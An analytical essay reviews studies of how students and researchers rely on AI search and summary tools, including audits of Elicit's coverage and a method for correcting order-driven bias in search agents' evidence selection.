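A student can learn less from a tool without believing anything false, so to measure over-reliance, researchers need questions with known answers and a tool that sometimes gets them wrong. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) describes an early experiment of this kind, in which people researched and compared products. Users of an LLM-based search tool finished faster and asked fewer but more complex questions. Their decisions were about as accurate as those of people using ordinary search when the tool's information was reliable, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. In a more recent experiment on health advice, chatbots did no better than Google at guiding the public to the correct diagnosis, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

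Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, measured students' over-reliance and asked whether they noticed it. In the experiment, 342 undergraduates at a Chinese university worked on 24 short tasks that covered logic and probability, reading tables and graphs, and judging whether a claim was credible. Each task had four options and one correct answer. Students first answered on their own. One group then consulted ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4 with web browsing turned off, and could ask two follow-up questions before deciding. A control group worked alone. A third group also used ChatGPT but had to answer questions about their reasoning first, and accepted fewer of its mistakes than the other ChatGPT group.

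Ren relied on ChatGPT's own mistakes, such as reading too much into a graph or giving a weak source too much credit, whereas the researchers in the mammography experiment had planted the wrong suggestions. ChatGPT's final recommendation was wrong on about a third of the tasks, or roughly eight per student. Students who freely consulted it accepted 62.4% of these wrong recommendations, or about five of the eight.

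That rate includes students who had already chosen the same wrong answer before they opened ChatGPT. The model's errors were plausible, so this may have happened fairly often, and 62.4% therefore overstates how often ChatGPT misled people. Students who used ChatGPT also did better overall, getting 72.4% of the tasks right, against 65.8% for the control group and 66.3% for ChatGPT's own recommendations. Their final confidence was 7.7 points higher than the control group's on a 100-point scale, and their accuracy was 6.6 points higher, so most of the extra confidence was justified on average. But a student who is more confident in general has less reason to look for the five mistakes.

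Ren defines reliance as the share of final answers that matched ChatGPT's and gives it as 0.59 for this group, which can't be right if the students answered 72.4% of tasks correctly. They accepted ChatGPT's mistakes on about 21% of all tasks (0.337 × 0.624), so a reliance of 0.59 would mean they matched a correct recommendation on 38%. The only other way they could answer correctly was to reject a wrong recommendation, which they can have done on at most 13% of tasks, so they would have scored at most 51%. To score 72.4%, they would have had to match ChatGPT on at least 81% of tasks. The 0.59 may be mislabelled, because Ren also reports that students changed their answers towards ChatGPT's on 58.6% of trials.

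The problem also affects Ren's conclusion that students underestimated ChatGPT's influence, because that comparison uses the reliance figure. Ren also converts reliance and perceived influence into standard scores across everyone who used ChatGPT. The difference between the two scores must then average zero across both ChatGPT groups, so it can only show that one group underestimated the influence more than the other. The reported averages for the two equal-sized groups, −0.22 and −0.02, don't average zero as they should. On the original seven-point scale, the students who used ChatGPT freely rated its influence at 5.23 on average, so they did acknowledge it.

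The students may still have been poor at telling which answers ChatGPT had influenced. From task to task, their ratings of its influence correlated only weakly (0.24) with whether their answer matched ChatGPT's. But this correlation could understate their awareness, because a student who already had the same answer as ChatGPT would be right to rate its influence as low. Ren's evidence that students accept wrong answers is much stronger than the evidence that they don't realise it.

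Students don't always rely on AI this much. Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found low reliance overall in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, which analysed 315 conversations between students and ChatGPT-4 during science, mathematics and economics quizzes in autumn 2023. Of the 216 students who were supposed to use ChatGPT, 34 never asked it about any problem. These students had spent the previous eight weeks working with peers and knew little about ChatGPT. In Ren's data, students who used generative AI more often also accepted more of its mistakes, while those who rated themselves better at evaluating AI output accepted fewer. Low reliance in 2023 may therefore have reflected unfamiliarity more than good judgement, although neither study tested this.

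### Judging a whole body of evidence

All of Ren's tasks fit on one screen, but a literature review requires people to weigh many sources that disagree. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to this in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They wrote 12 mock search results on each of four disputed health topics: raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food. For each topic, four results emphasised benefits, four emphasised harms and four were neutral. GPT-4o then summarised the results in 100 words, instructed to mention only the benefits or only the harms. The researchers showed 2,004 US adults a page with all 12 results, and about four in five also saw one of the summaries.

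The summaries only repeated information already on the page, but they still changed people's attitudes. On a six-point scale from unfavourable to favourable, the benefit summaries raised the average by 0.38 points compared with no summary, and the harm summaries lowered it by 0.40. These effects are modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation each, but they left the two groups almost 0.8 points apart on average after seeing the same balanced evidence. People who saw a summary spent about as long on the page as those who didn't, so extra reading time doesn't explain the difference.

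Benefit summaries changed attitudes more among people who said they knew little about the topic, while harm summaries had about the same effect however familiar people said they were with it. The researchers asked about familiarity after people had read the page, so the page may have affected some of those answers.

This is the best evidence in this group of experiments that leaving things out of a summary can change a reader's view, and it rules out the explanation that the AI group had less information. It is a limited guide to research, though, because participants couldn't click on the results and didn't run a search. They also rated whether something, such as drinking raw milk, is good or bad, not what the evidence about it shows. Xu and colleagues didn't test a balanced summary or one written by a person, so the effect may come from one-sided summaries in general and have little to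 do with AI.

The most direct test appears to be missing from the published research. It would be a trial in which novices judge a body of studies whose overall result experts already know, some of them with an AI summary and some without. The experiments above each have only part of what it would need:

| Experiment | AI tool | What it measured | Same information available to both groups? | Known right answers? |
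|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stadler and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Effort, recommendation and reasons | No | No |
| Melumad and Yun | ChatGPT and Google's AI Overview | Self-reported learning, written advice | In one experiment | No |
| Mittal and colleagues | ChatGPT | Learning | No | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | New arguments, critical reasoning | No | No |
| Ren | GPT-5.4 | Reliance, perceived influence, final answer | Same tasks, plus ChatGPT's advice | Yes |
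| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Attitudes | Yes | No |

Such a trial wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could take a question that a good systematic review has already answered, such as a version of the school start times question with 20 relevant studies. Three groups of students would get all 20 abstracts. The second group would also get an accurate AI summary of all 20 studies, and the third an accurate summary of only 12, chosen so that the eight omitted studies mostly point the other way. All the students would then say which way the evidence points, how strongly, and how sure they are. Because both summaries are accurate, a difference between the second and third groups would show the effect of the missing studies. A fourth group could get the partial summary without the abstracts, which is closer to what a student sees when a tool has done the searching.

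## Researchers using tools that hide how papers were chosen

Most people in the experiments so far were students or members of the public. Working researchers might do better with the same tools, because they know their field and have searched its literature without AI. For *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran a think-aloud study, watching 15 researchers say what they were thinking as they worked. The team describes 11 as doctoral students, although its participant table lists ten. Most of these students were well into their PhDs, and many participants had learned to do research before AI tools were common. Their fields ranged from astrophysics to industrial labour history.

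Each session took place over Zoom, lasted 60 to 90 minutes and had five tasks:

1. Explore a research area with any AI tool the participant liked, starting from one known paper (a "seed paper").
2. Use ResearchRabbit to find two to four lines of research leading from a seed paper, and outline a possible literature review.
3. Use Elicit to find more papers on one of those lines, and think up research questions.
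4. Judge the summaries or outlines that Elicit wrote, and improve them where necessary.
5. Discuss how the tools might fit into the participant's own projects.

A ResearchRabbit user supplies one or more papers and gets a map of related ones. According to Cole's review, *Product: ResearchRabbit*, the tool finds earlier and later work mainly through citations. Its "similar work" feature depends more on an algorithm, which the company explained only as citation networks and "some additional magic". (Cole reviewed an older version, and ResearchRabbit (2025) has since announced new search features.)

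When a user types a question into Elicit, the software searches more than 126 million papers by meaning, as Shahid Ahmad of Elicit explained in an email to users. A quick search returns up to eight papers with a summary. A longer report returns up to 500 results and explains whether each one is relevant. ResearchRabbit leaves the user with papers to read, while Elicit also summarizes them.

### Why is a paper missing?

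Nine of the 15 participants said they didn't know where the tools' material came from or how the tools selected it. A doctoral student in library sciences didn't know how many databases one tool could search, so couldn't have reported the search properly in a study. Another participant couldn't work out why a tool added particular papers after a search. Gautam and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether a tool excluded a paper or failed to find it.

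Zhou and Bishtawi (2026), in *Keywords are not dead but discovery is no longer just search*, noticed the same problem when they compared Elicit, SciSpace, Consensus and Scite. If a keyword search goes badly, a researcher can change the terms and see how the results change. With the AI tools, they write, users often can't tell whether the collection lacks a paper, the software misinterpreted the question, or the retrieval failed.

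Suppose a student knows of a large trial of later school start times, and an AI summary doesn't mention it. There are at least four possible reasons, and each calls for a different response:

| What happened to the trial | What the student should do |
|---|---|
| The tool's collection doesn't include it | Search another database |
| The software searched for the wrong words | Rephrase the question |
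| The search found it but ranked it too low | Ask for more results |
| The model judged it irrelevant | Read it and decide whether the model was right |

The finished summary looks the same in all four cases. Elicit's longer reports help a little, because a student who finds the trial among the 500 results can see how the model assessed it. If the trial isn't there, the student still can't tell which of the other explanations is correct.

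That student at least knows the trial exists. A student who doesn't know has to consider a fifth possibility, that nobody has run such a trial. This matters in research because people choose projects by looking for gaps in the literature. One participant mentioned using ChatGPT or Perplexity for background reading, an overview of the literature, or finding a research gap. Gautam and colleagues give this as an example of keeping AI to low-stakes work. I'd count the first two uses as fairly low-stakes, but not the third, because somebody could spend a year on a gap that exists only in the tool's search.

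### What experienced researchers use instead

Participants couldn't inspect the search, so they judged the papers mainly by whether they knew the authors. They were more inclined to trust a new paper by someone who had done good work before, even in an unfamiliar journal. When they didn't recognise anyone, they looked at the methods, the citation count, the topic and the place of publication. One participant compared the error bars and the number of data points in a plot with those from earlier projects.

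Researchers also searched selectively before they had AI tools. For *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence*, Vasu, Doneva and Ineichen (2026) interviewed 13 people in Switzerland who use or oversee animal research. The interviewees mostly searched PubMed and Google Scholar, and found fully systematic searches too demanding for many decisions. Some chose what to read first by citation counts, journal reputation or a laboratory's track record. It is therefore often fairer to compare an AI tool with a person's quick, selective search, which also has many gaps.

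Most of these signs, including citation counts and journal names, only help researchers judge papers the tool has returned. Researchers who know the people in their field can sometimes also spot missing papers. For example, a specialist who knows that three groups have run trials of school start times will notice if the summary mentions only two.

Newcomers to a field can read a citation count as easily as a professor can, but the authors' names mean little to them, and they may not know which journals are good or how large an error bar should be. This leaves them to judge papers by the most superficial signs. Citation counts are also weaker evidence when a tool has already used them to rank papers, as OpenScholar does. A highly cited paper gets into the answer partly because it is highly cited, and readers then take its citation count as a sign that the tool chose well.

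Reputation can mislead experts too. One neuroscientist told Vasu and colleagues about a high-impact paper whose flaws people found only when they tried to replicate it.

Participants also tried to get better results by writing longer, more specific prompts. Three said this took extra time and effort. Gautam and colleagues add that it may be especially hard for students new to an area, which seems right, because writing a precise prompt requires knowing the field's vocabulary.

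### The burden of checking

Eight of the 15 participants resorted to checking names, dates and citations by hand, sometimes the same ones several times. Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025), in *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, found much the same in interviews with eight researchers, from PhD students to faculty, who already used generative AI in their writing. These researchers all checked the AI's work in stages, first that the papers it suggested were on topic, then that its summaries were accurate, and then that its redrafting hadn't changed the meaning or moved a citation to the wrong sentence.

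Interviewees also did this checking across several tools. One biologist, who called language models "a daily toolkit", would copy a title from ChatGPT into Google Scholar to see whether the paper was real. "I wish I could trust it, but I can't," the biologist said. Some interviewees split their work between separate chats, and the tools did not record which claims they had already checked. A researcher returning to a draft a month later might have to check them all again.

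The two studies support each other fairly well, since Nogueira and colleagues mostly asked people to describe their habits, while Gautam and colleagues watched people work. But participants in both studies were complaining partly about general chatbots. Nogueira's interviewees most often used ChatGPT and Gemini, and several of the sharpest remarks in Gautam's think-aloud study concern ChatGPT, not Elicit or ResearchRabbit. Gautam and colleagues' counts don't separate the tools.

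Invented references are an easier problem to solve than hidden selection. In *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me*, Aaron Tay argues that fabrication is a real danger when a language model answers from memory, but mostly manageable when software makes the model check each claim against an independent source. Tay is a librarian who tests these tools and broadly favours them. If he is right, researchers may soon spend less time checking whether papers exist, but they would still not know what the search had missed.

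Checking the citations in a summary won't uncover a paper that it doesn't cite. Using several tools is a better approach, and one of Vasu and colleagues' interviewees never relied on a single AI tool for fear of missing studies. A second tool is a much better check if it searches a different source, but different products may use the same one. Elicit searches the Semantic Scholar collection, and the version of ResearchRabbit that Cole reviewed used Semantic Scholar's search engine for subjects outside medicine.

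### How wary are researchers?

The participants in the think-aloud study clearly didn't trust AI answers just because they were fluent. Ten of the 15 used AI only for low-stakes tasks. Seven objected to its confident tone, and one of them had given up on AI tools after too many confident but poorly grounded answers. Gautam says in UT iSchool's *What Are Best Practices for AI Use in Early-Stage Scientific Research?* (2026) that the more confident a tool sounded, the more suspicious the researchers became.

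If a tool sounds equally sure about everything, researchers who distrust its tone still can't use it to tell which sentences need checking. They have to check everything or guess, and some may also reject good material, which would be under-reliance. Gautam and colleagues planted no errors and didn't count how often participants accepted wrong claims or rejected correct ones. We therefore can't conclude from their participants' wariness that researchers do better than Ren's students, who accepted 62.4% of wrong recommendations.

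Participants may also have been more cautious in this study than in ordinary work, because they knew they were being watched and one task explicitly asked them to evaluate what the AI had written. Researchers who are tired and facing a deadline may well check less. Gautam says that thinking aloud reduces observer effects compared with a survey, but the published study includes the caveat that putting a judgement into words may change it.

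The sample is also small, and the team recruited it through mailing lists, personal contacts, online channels and conference posters. Even if the 15 had been chosen at random, a count of nine would be compatible with anywhere from about 36% to 80% of researchers. The counts suggest that these concerns are common, but not precisely how common.

Other researchers seem less cautious. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of a system for AI-assisted systematic reviews, 63 people briefly tried the software and rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports without further human checking. On a five-point scale, 12 of the 40 who identified as researchers (30%) and 10 of the 23 who didn't (43.5%) chose 4 or 5. This is weak evidence that researchers are warier than other people, because a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −11 to +38 percentage points. The ratings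 also measure only trust, so some of these 22 people might still have checked the output.

One of Vasu and colleagues' interviewees, a pharmaceutical scientist, had largely replaced manual searching with AI tools, including Google's Gemini Deep Research, but worried that AI might systematically make animal findings look more applicable to humans than they are. Another interviewee had stopped using AI to find literature after it produced too many invented sources. In *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape* (2026), a survey respondent was happy for AI to summarise literature but did not want researchers always to rely on it to select papers. I think that distinction is sensible, but it is hard to maintain with a search agent, which does both jobs at once.

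Gautam and colleagues report in their think-aloud study that AI seemed particularly valuable for a first look at an unfamiliar area, where participants tended to start with it. This worries me more than anything else in the study, because researchers know the fewest authors there and are least likely to notice a gap. Even a careful astrophysicist is a newcomer when starting to read about sleep research. General scepticism and good habits will help, but a newcomer still won't know which papers ought to be included.

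### Should undergraduates use them?

Participants in the think-aloud study also raised concerns about junior researchers. One associate professor said that students "would never know the applicability of information" from an AI tool. This is an informed opinion from someone who teaches, but the study did not test it, and none of the 15 participants was an undergraduate.

Tay makes the case at more length in *Why use of new AI enhanced tools that help with literature review*..., an essay against undergraduate use that he wrote when ChatGPT's Canvas feature was new. He compares the AI tools to calculators, which schools keep from children until they have learned arithmetic. He thinks even this comparison is too generous, because calculators are reliable and well understood, and giving AI tools to first-year students is more like giving them the first prototypes.

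The comparison contains two arguments. The first is that students who let software do a literature review won't learn to do one themselves, and the second is that they can't catch the software's mistakes. Tay writes that experienced researchers, by contrast, can tell a good review from a bad one and typically know at least one subject well enough to test a tool on it. Better software would weaken the argument about mistakes but not the one about learning, which it might even strengthen because students would have fewer reasons to look for themselves.

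Tay also recalls that first-year students he taught tended to settle on an argument and then look for references to support it. Some insisted that a paper making their exact point must exist, though they had never seen one. AI writing tools that suggest a citation for a highlighted sentence make it much easier to work this way. Tay found that a determined user could even get citations for the claim that the earth is flat.

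Tay is content for novices to use ResearchRabbit and similar tools alongside keyword searches, since for the user they are much like an ordinary search engine. The participants' complaints about opaque selection suggest that he is a little too generous to these tools. Still, students given a list of papers have to open some of them to learn what they found, which they could skip if they were given a written answer. Tay was ambivalent about search agents, which often find better papers but might leave students unable to search without them.

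One argument for these tools is that they help beginners get started. The Research Council of Lithuania's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2026) reports on a study by Vanesa Zaicaitė, a student at Vilnius University, who tried AI tools at different stages of a literature search. She concluded that they give beginners a quick overview of a topic. Zhou and Bishtawi also found them good for getting oriented in an unfamiliar literature. In *Build information literacy with AI* (2026), the librarian Callum Perry argues that universities should teach students what the tools do well and badly. Tay concedes that students already use the tools and that refusing to train students could do them a disservice.

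But Zaicaitė also found that it wasn't always clear how the tools filtered results, that some papers were off topic, and that using the tools well requires a solid understanding of the research process, which beginners lack. A fast overview can also be wrong, and the Research Council's account includes no measure of whether beginners understood a topic correctly. An overview is probably safer to use for finding search terms and names to follow up than for judging what the evidence shows.

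Tay's more recent writing supports the argument about learning more than the argument about mistakes. In *AI Academic Search and the Missing Middle of Literature Discovery*, he says that the better tools now suit researchers writing ordinary literature reviews but are overkill for a first-year essay, which needs only a few credible sources. He adds that a student whose first search returns exactly the right papers learns nothing transferable about searching. He doesn't think this justifies bad search engines, and elsewhere he rejects the idea that sorting through irrelevant results is good for students.

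A reader of Tay's retrospective who works in healthcare replied that most undergraduates will never be researchers. They will go into practice, where they often need evidence quickly and can't access the big databases. The reader suggested that universities might therefore do better to teach them Elicit or Consensus than search techniques they will forget. This is a strong argument about convenience, but practitioners who know no other way to search can't look for papers the tool left out.

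## How missed papers and search order change the conclusion

Someone reading an AI summary usually can't tell why a paper is missing, as researchers in the think-aloud study complained. An auditor can find out more by listing the papers a careful search turns up and checking how many the tool returns. Leon and Kudelka (2026) did this in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows* with four widely available tools, under conditions meant to resemble a student's. They compared the results with a librarian's list built from Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar, in which each paper had a verified DOI, its permanent identifying code.

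Leon and Kudelka compared two ways of using the tools. In the first, a tool received a request in ordinary language and had to list 20 papers. In the second, it translated the request into a Boolean query (keywords joined by AND, OR and NOT) for Scopus to run. They did 16 runs in total, or two for each combination of tool and method if they divided the runs evenly.

When the researchers used ordinary language, the tools often returned fewer papers than requested, repeatedly gave faulty reference details, and produced lists that overlapped little with the librarian's. With Boolean queries, more runs returned the requested number of papers and more of the records were traceable. But the results still changed when the researchers repeated a run. Scopus should return the same papers for the same query on the same day, so the most likely cause is that the tools generated a different query each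 time.

Sixteen runs are too few to rank the tools. Low overlap isn't always a fault, because a tool may find good papers that the librarian missed. The changes between runs are harder to justify. A student could confirm that all 20 references are genuine, but running the same search a minute later would have produced a different list.

### Two people, one question

Tay calls a search reproducible if running it again gives the same results, whether seconds later or in another session, and notes that this depends heavily on how the tool searches. Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, tested something close to this with 13 librarians in Massachusetts. Between four and eight of them gave each of six chat tools the same two requests, one about patient education and one about low-bacteria diets, and then asked three times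 for more papers. (One tool, OpenEvidence, allowed only two follow-ups.)

Most of the tools gave different librarians largely different papers. ChatGPT, for example, listed 29 distinct real papers a total of 52 times, or about 1.8 times each on average. Six or seven librarians used ChatGPT, so each had at most about a 30% chance of seeing a given paper, even after four requests. By contrast, everyone who ran the team's PubMed searches would have seen the same list.

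The librarians collected these results in August and September 2024, using various versions of general chatbots, and 70% of ChatGPT's references were invented. Newer tools invent far fewer references, but it is less clear whether they have become more consistent. In the talk *Does Agentic Deep Search Converge?* (June 2026), Tay asked whether search agents return essentially the same core papers when a search is rerun or reworded. Tay has since described the results, from the search agents Undermind and Consensus, as "interestingly wrong", without giving figures.

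### How much of the literature Elicit finds

*Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) gives the most detailed figures on coverage. In February and March 2025, Lau and Golder put the questions from four recent reviews to the paid version of Elicit, using its mode for systematic reviews. The reviews covered the harms of vaping, the cost-effectiveness of physical activity programmes, drugs in fertility treatment, and breast reconstruction. For each question, Elicit picked the 500 papers it ranked most relevant, then screened them against criteria that Lau and Golder had matched to the original review.

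On average, Elicit's final selection included 39.5% of the eligible publications, compared with 94.5% for the original reviews. Elicit's coverage ranged from 25.5% for physical activity to 69.2% for fertility drugs. Lau and Golder suggest that questions about drugs are easier because their criteria are clearer. If so, a question about school start times is probably more like the two public health topics, where Elicit found only about a quarter of the eligible publications.

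They also recorded at which stage Elicit lost each publication, and checked whether the ones it never found were in Semantic Scholar, the collection it searches. Adding up the four cases gives a rare answer to the question of why papers are missing:

| What happened to the publications in the original reviews | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit found and kept them | 70 | 36% |
| Elicit found them but screened them out | 34 | 17% |
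| They were in Semantic Scholar but not in Elicit's 500 results | 76 | 39% |
| They were not in Semantic Scholar | 15 | 8% |

Gaps in Elicit's collection therefore explain only 15 of the 125 missed publications. Most of the missed publications were available to Elicit, but its search either didn't match them to the question or ranked them too low. Paywalls may have contributed, but about two thirds of those 76 publications were open access.

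The screening stage lost fewer publications, but some of its decisions look arbitrary. Elicit excluded one study that met every other criterion because its score was 4.8 and the cut-off was "greater than 4.8", yet Elicit included several other studies with the same score. It also treated two copies of one paper as separate studies, scored one 4.1 and the other 4.8, and kept only the second. In the physical activity case, it let through nine papers from before 2015 despite an explicit instruction to exclude them.

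The original human reviewers also missed 11 eligible publications that Elicit found, many of them in places that the major medical databases don't index. The comparison overstates how complete both searches were, because Lau and Golder could count only publications that at least one search had found, and nobody knows how many both missed.

Lau and Golder were impressed that 41.8% of the papers Elicit kept were eligible, against an average of 7.55% for the reviewers' original searches. But they calculated Elicit's figure after screening and the reviewers' figure before screening. Of the 500 papers Elicit started with in each case, an average of about 5.8% were known to be eligible, so its search was no more precise than the reviewers'. Screening helps newcomers by giving them a short list of mostly relevant papers, but such a list looks complete even when eligible papers are missing.

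Elicit has probably improved over time. Lau and Golder cite a test from April 2023 in which it found 3 of the 17 studies in a review (17.6%). In their own four cases, it found between 24.0% and 66.7%, calculated the same way. Elicit has also changed since their test. For *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, a 2026 scoping review, it ranked 5,000 records in a single July search, ten times as many as in Lau and Golder's test. A longer list should recover some papers that used to rank too low, but not papers that the screening stage discards. In the July search, Elicit advanced only 20 of the 5,000 records to full-text screening. Nobody appears to have repeated the four-review comparison on the newer version.

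### Relevant papers, incomplete evidence

A more recent test in cardiology shows that a tool can score well on relevance and still miss much of the evidence. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5, Elicit, Consensus, Scite and PubMed on questions about cardiac resynchronisation therapy, a type of pacemaker treatment. Three specialists rated the papers without knowing which tool had found them. Typically, 90% of the papers in a ChatGPT-5 list were relevant, the highest share among the five tools.

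The researchers also checked whether the tools had found the 59 studies in four high-quality human reviews of the same topics. The five tools together missed 26 of them, partly because the researchers looked at only the top ten papers for each query. For a fairer comparison, they asked ChatGPT-5 for exactly as many clinical studies as each review contained. It listed 25 of the 59 (42%). The specialists rated 18 of the 34 it missed as relevant, and seven of those 34 were among the key studies on their topic.

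ChatGPT-5 filled the other 34 places with papers that the reviews didn't include. Ten of these were invented, and the specialists rated 12 of the 24 real papers as relevant and seven as key. ChatGPT-5 and the human reviewers therefore each found seven key studies that the other lacked. This is a good result for ChatGPT-5 and a reason to use both methods. Anyone who uses only one could miss key studies, especially since the reader of a list that is 90% relevant has no obvious reason to keep looking. Di Febo and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they can't say how much the lists would have changed on a second attempt.

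### Papers that agents never find, and papers they drop

Search agents might do better, since they can try again when a search goes badly. *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026 on the harder task of finding earlier papers that could inspire a research project. In the study, 184 computer scientists reconstructed the questions behind 207 of their own finished projects and marked which earlier papers had helped or could have helped. An agent then received one of the 894 questions and had to find the marked papers among about 191,000 that predated the project.

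Kim and colleagues counted how many of the credited papers an agent found while searching, and how many it put in its final top 20. An agent running on GPT-4.1 found 46% of them, and its final lists contained about 42%. These averages aren't quite comparable, because the first weights every paper equally and the second weights every question equally. The agent missed more than half of the credited papers because they never appeared in any of its searches, and it dropped few of those it found.

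Searching repeatedly didn't help. The agent used a retrieval program that ranks papers by similarity in meaning. When the best program of this kind was run once on the original question, its top 20 included 48% of the papers the scientists had credited. Rewriting the questions didn't consistently improve the results, and letting the agent read beyond the abstracts made little difference. This is partly because the credited papers were no more similar to the question than related papers the scientists had rejected. Even an agent that reasons well about what it reads has to find the right papers first, and all its queries go through the same kind of ranking.

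Agents running on Claude Fable 5.1, a stronger model that Anthropic released in September 2026, did somewhat better, reaching about 51%. But the finished projects may have been in its training data, so Kim and colleagues treat this score as a generous upper reference point.

Papers that inspire a project are often unexpected, so these percentages would probably be higher for an ordinary question, such as whether later school start times improve exam results. The scientists also judged with hindsight, and people who worked on the same project don't fully agree. In a small check on one paper, co-authors marked only 43–60% of the papers that the first author had credited. Even a perfect search would therefore score well below 100% by another author's standard. Still, this system, like Elicit, lost more papers by never finding them than by finding and rejecting them.

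### When missing papers tilt the answer

Missed papers bias the conclusion when the chance of finding a study depends on what the study found. If a tool instead finds 12 of 20 studies and misses the other eight at random, the 12 will usually point in roughly the same direction as the full set, with more uncertainty.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measured this kind of bias in search agents. They start from a candidate pool, a fixed set of documents on one question, and give each document a score between −1 and +1 for the direction of its evidence. They then compare two averages:

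$$\text{pool average}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Y_i \qquad\qquad \text{average of documents read}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}Y_{J_t}$$

Here $N$ is the number of documents in the pool and $Y_i$ is the score of document $i$. The agent opens $T$ documents, and $J_t$ is the one it opens at step $t$. The difference between the two averages measures how far the scores of the documents the agent opened differ, on average, from those of the whole pool.

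Suppose that ten studies bear on school start times. Five find that later starts improve results (+1 each) and five find that they make results worse (−1 each), so the pool average is 0. An agent that reads three supporting studies and one opposing study gets

$$\frac{1+1+1-1}{4}=+0.5$$

and would reasonably report that most of the evidence favours later starts. If it reads one supporting study and three opposing ones, it gets −0.5 and would report the reverse. Every citation in both reports could be accurate. A reader who checked all four sources would find no mistake, which sets this problem apart from citations that don't support their claims.

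A lopsided selection can also occur by chance, so it doesn't prove that the search was biased. Someone who picked four of these ten studies at random would get an even split only 48% of the time. They would get three supporting studies and one opposing study 24% of the time, and the reverse just as often. These errors cancel out over many draws, but a bias in the search would not. A reader has only one report, and it takes many runs to tell bias from chance.

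### How early results steer the rest of the search

An agent chooses each query after reading the results of the last one, so the study it happens to open first can affect the rest of the search. If that study supports later start times, the agent may search for similar work, open more studies that support them, and stop before it reaches studies that don't.

Xiao and colleagues tested this by changing only the order of the documents. They used Open Deep Research, a search agent with public code, and replaced its search tool with one that covered a fixed set of documents for and against debatable claims. Each pair of runs used the same claim, first query and random numbers. In one run the search tool favoured supporting documents, and in the other it favoured opposing ones. By the fourth search, the two runs had produced different queries in 63.9% of pairs and selected different sequences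 of documents in 75.0%.

After two documents, the averages in the two runs differed by 0.58 points on a scale that spans two points. A single document can produce a gap this large. When an agent has read two documents, swapping a supporting one for an opposing one moves the average by a full point.

The evidence on stopping early is weaker. In a separate experiment on medical questions, Xiao and colleagues ran an agent 4,800 times, varying whether it chose its documents or received random ones, and whether it decided when to stop or had to continue for ten rounds. For a given question, the effect of letting the agent choose its documents was fairly repeatable, at about 0.68 on a measure where 1 means perfectly consistent. The effect of letting it stop early scored only about 0.10. Agents that could decide when to stop did so after about five rounds, so they read less, but on these questions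 stopping early seems to add noise more than it shifts the results in a consistent direction.

Tay argues that calling this flattery confuses a ranking with an opinion, since a retrieval system simply returns whatever it ranks highest. That is a fair description of a single search. With an agent, the ranking also influences the next query, so the results can become increasingly one-sided without any tendency to flatter the user.

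### Correcting for what the agent was likely to read

Xiao and colleagues propose Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), which works much like the weighting of an opinion poll. If young people are half as likely as everyone else to answer a pollster, each young person who does answer counts double. CESS likewise gives more weight to documents the agent was less likely to select, using a record of how likely it was to select each one.

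In the school example, picking at random would give each of the ten studies a 10% chance at every step. Suppose the log records a 15% chance for each supporting study and a 5% chance for each opposing study. A supporting study was then one and a half times as likely to come up as under random picking, so it counts as two thirds of a study. An opposing study was half as likely, so it counts as two. The agent read three supporting studies and one opposing study, which now count as two on each side. Its corrected average is therefore 0, the same as the average for all ten studies.

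The figures in that example work out neatly because the agent read the mix of studies expected from its probabilities. If it had read two studies from each side, its plain average would have been exactly right, and the same weights would have moved it to −0.67. The method is right on average over many runs, but it can make the estimate much worse in a single short run.

CESS limits this problem in two ways. First, a separate model predicts the score of every document in the pool before the search, including those the agent will never open, and the weights apply only to the difference between a document's real score and its predicted score. Second, CESS keeps only part of the resulting correction (about 55% in the main medical test and 50% in the test on the public agent), so the estimate stays closer to the prediction. CESS also accounts for the chance that a search would have stopped before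 reaching a given document.

All of this works only if every document has some chance of being selected. If two of the ten studies could never come up, weighting could not recover their findings, and CESS would instead give a range, 0.4 points wide in this case. With a search tool that always returns the same top results, most of the pool may be out of reach. Xiao and colleagues simulated such a case, in which only 3.6% of documents were reachable on average. The ranges always contained the right answer, but they would have had to cover about 96% of the scale, which is too wide to be informative.

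Developers and auditors can therefore use CESS, because they can build a search tool that records its probabilities, but a student with a finished report can't.

### Does the correction work?

The main test used 200 questions from medical systematic reviews. Their candidate pools held 3,169 studies, about 16 per question. Two language models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, ran three searches on each question, with four rounds per search. One search used the original ranking, one ranked supporting studies first, and one ranked opposing studies first. The second test ran the public agent 216 times, using 36 claims, two orders and three repeats. The figures for that agent cover its first two documents.

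In the table, "error" is the average distance from the pool average, and "sensitivity to order" is how much an estimate changes when the order switches from supporting-first to opposing-first. Lower values are better for both.

| Estimate | Medical questions: error | Medical questions: sensitivity to order | Public agent: error | Public agent: sensitivity to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
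| Prediction alone, ignoring what the agent read | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Full correction | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| CESS (partial correction) | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

On the medical questions, CESS reduced error by 9.2% and sensitivity to order by 39.4%, compared with the average of the documents read. With the public agent, the reductions were 60.1% and 87.2%.

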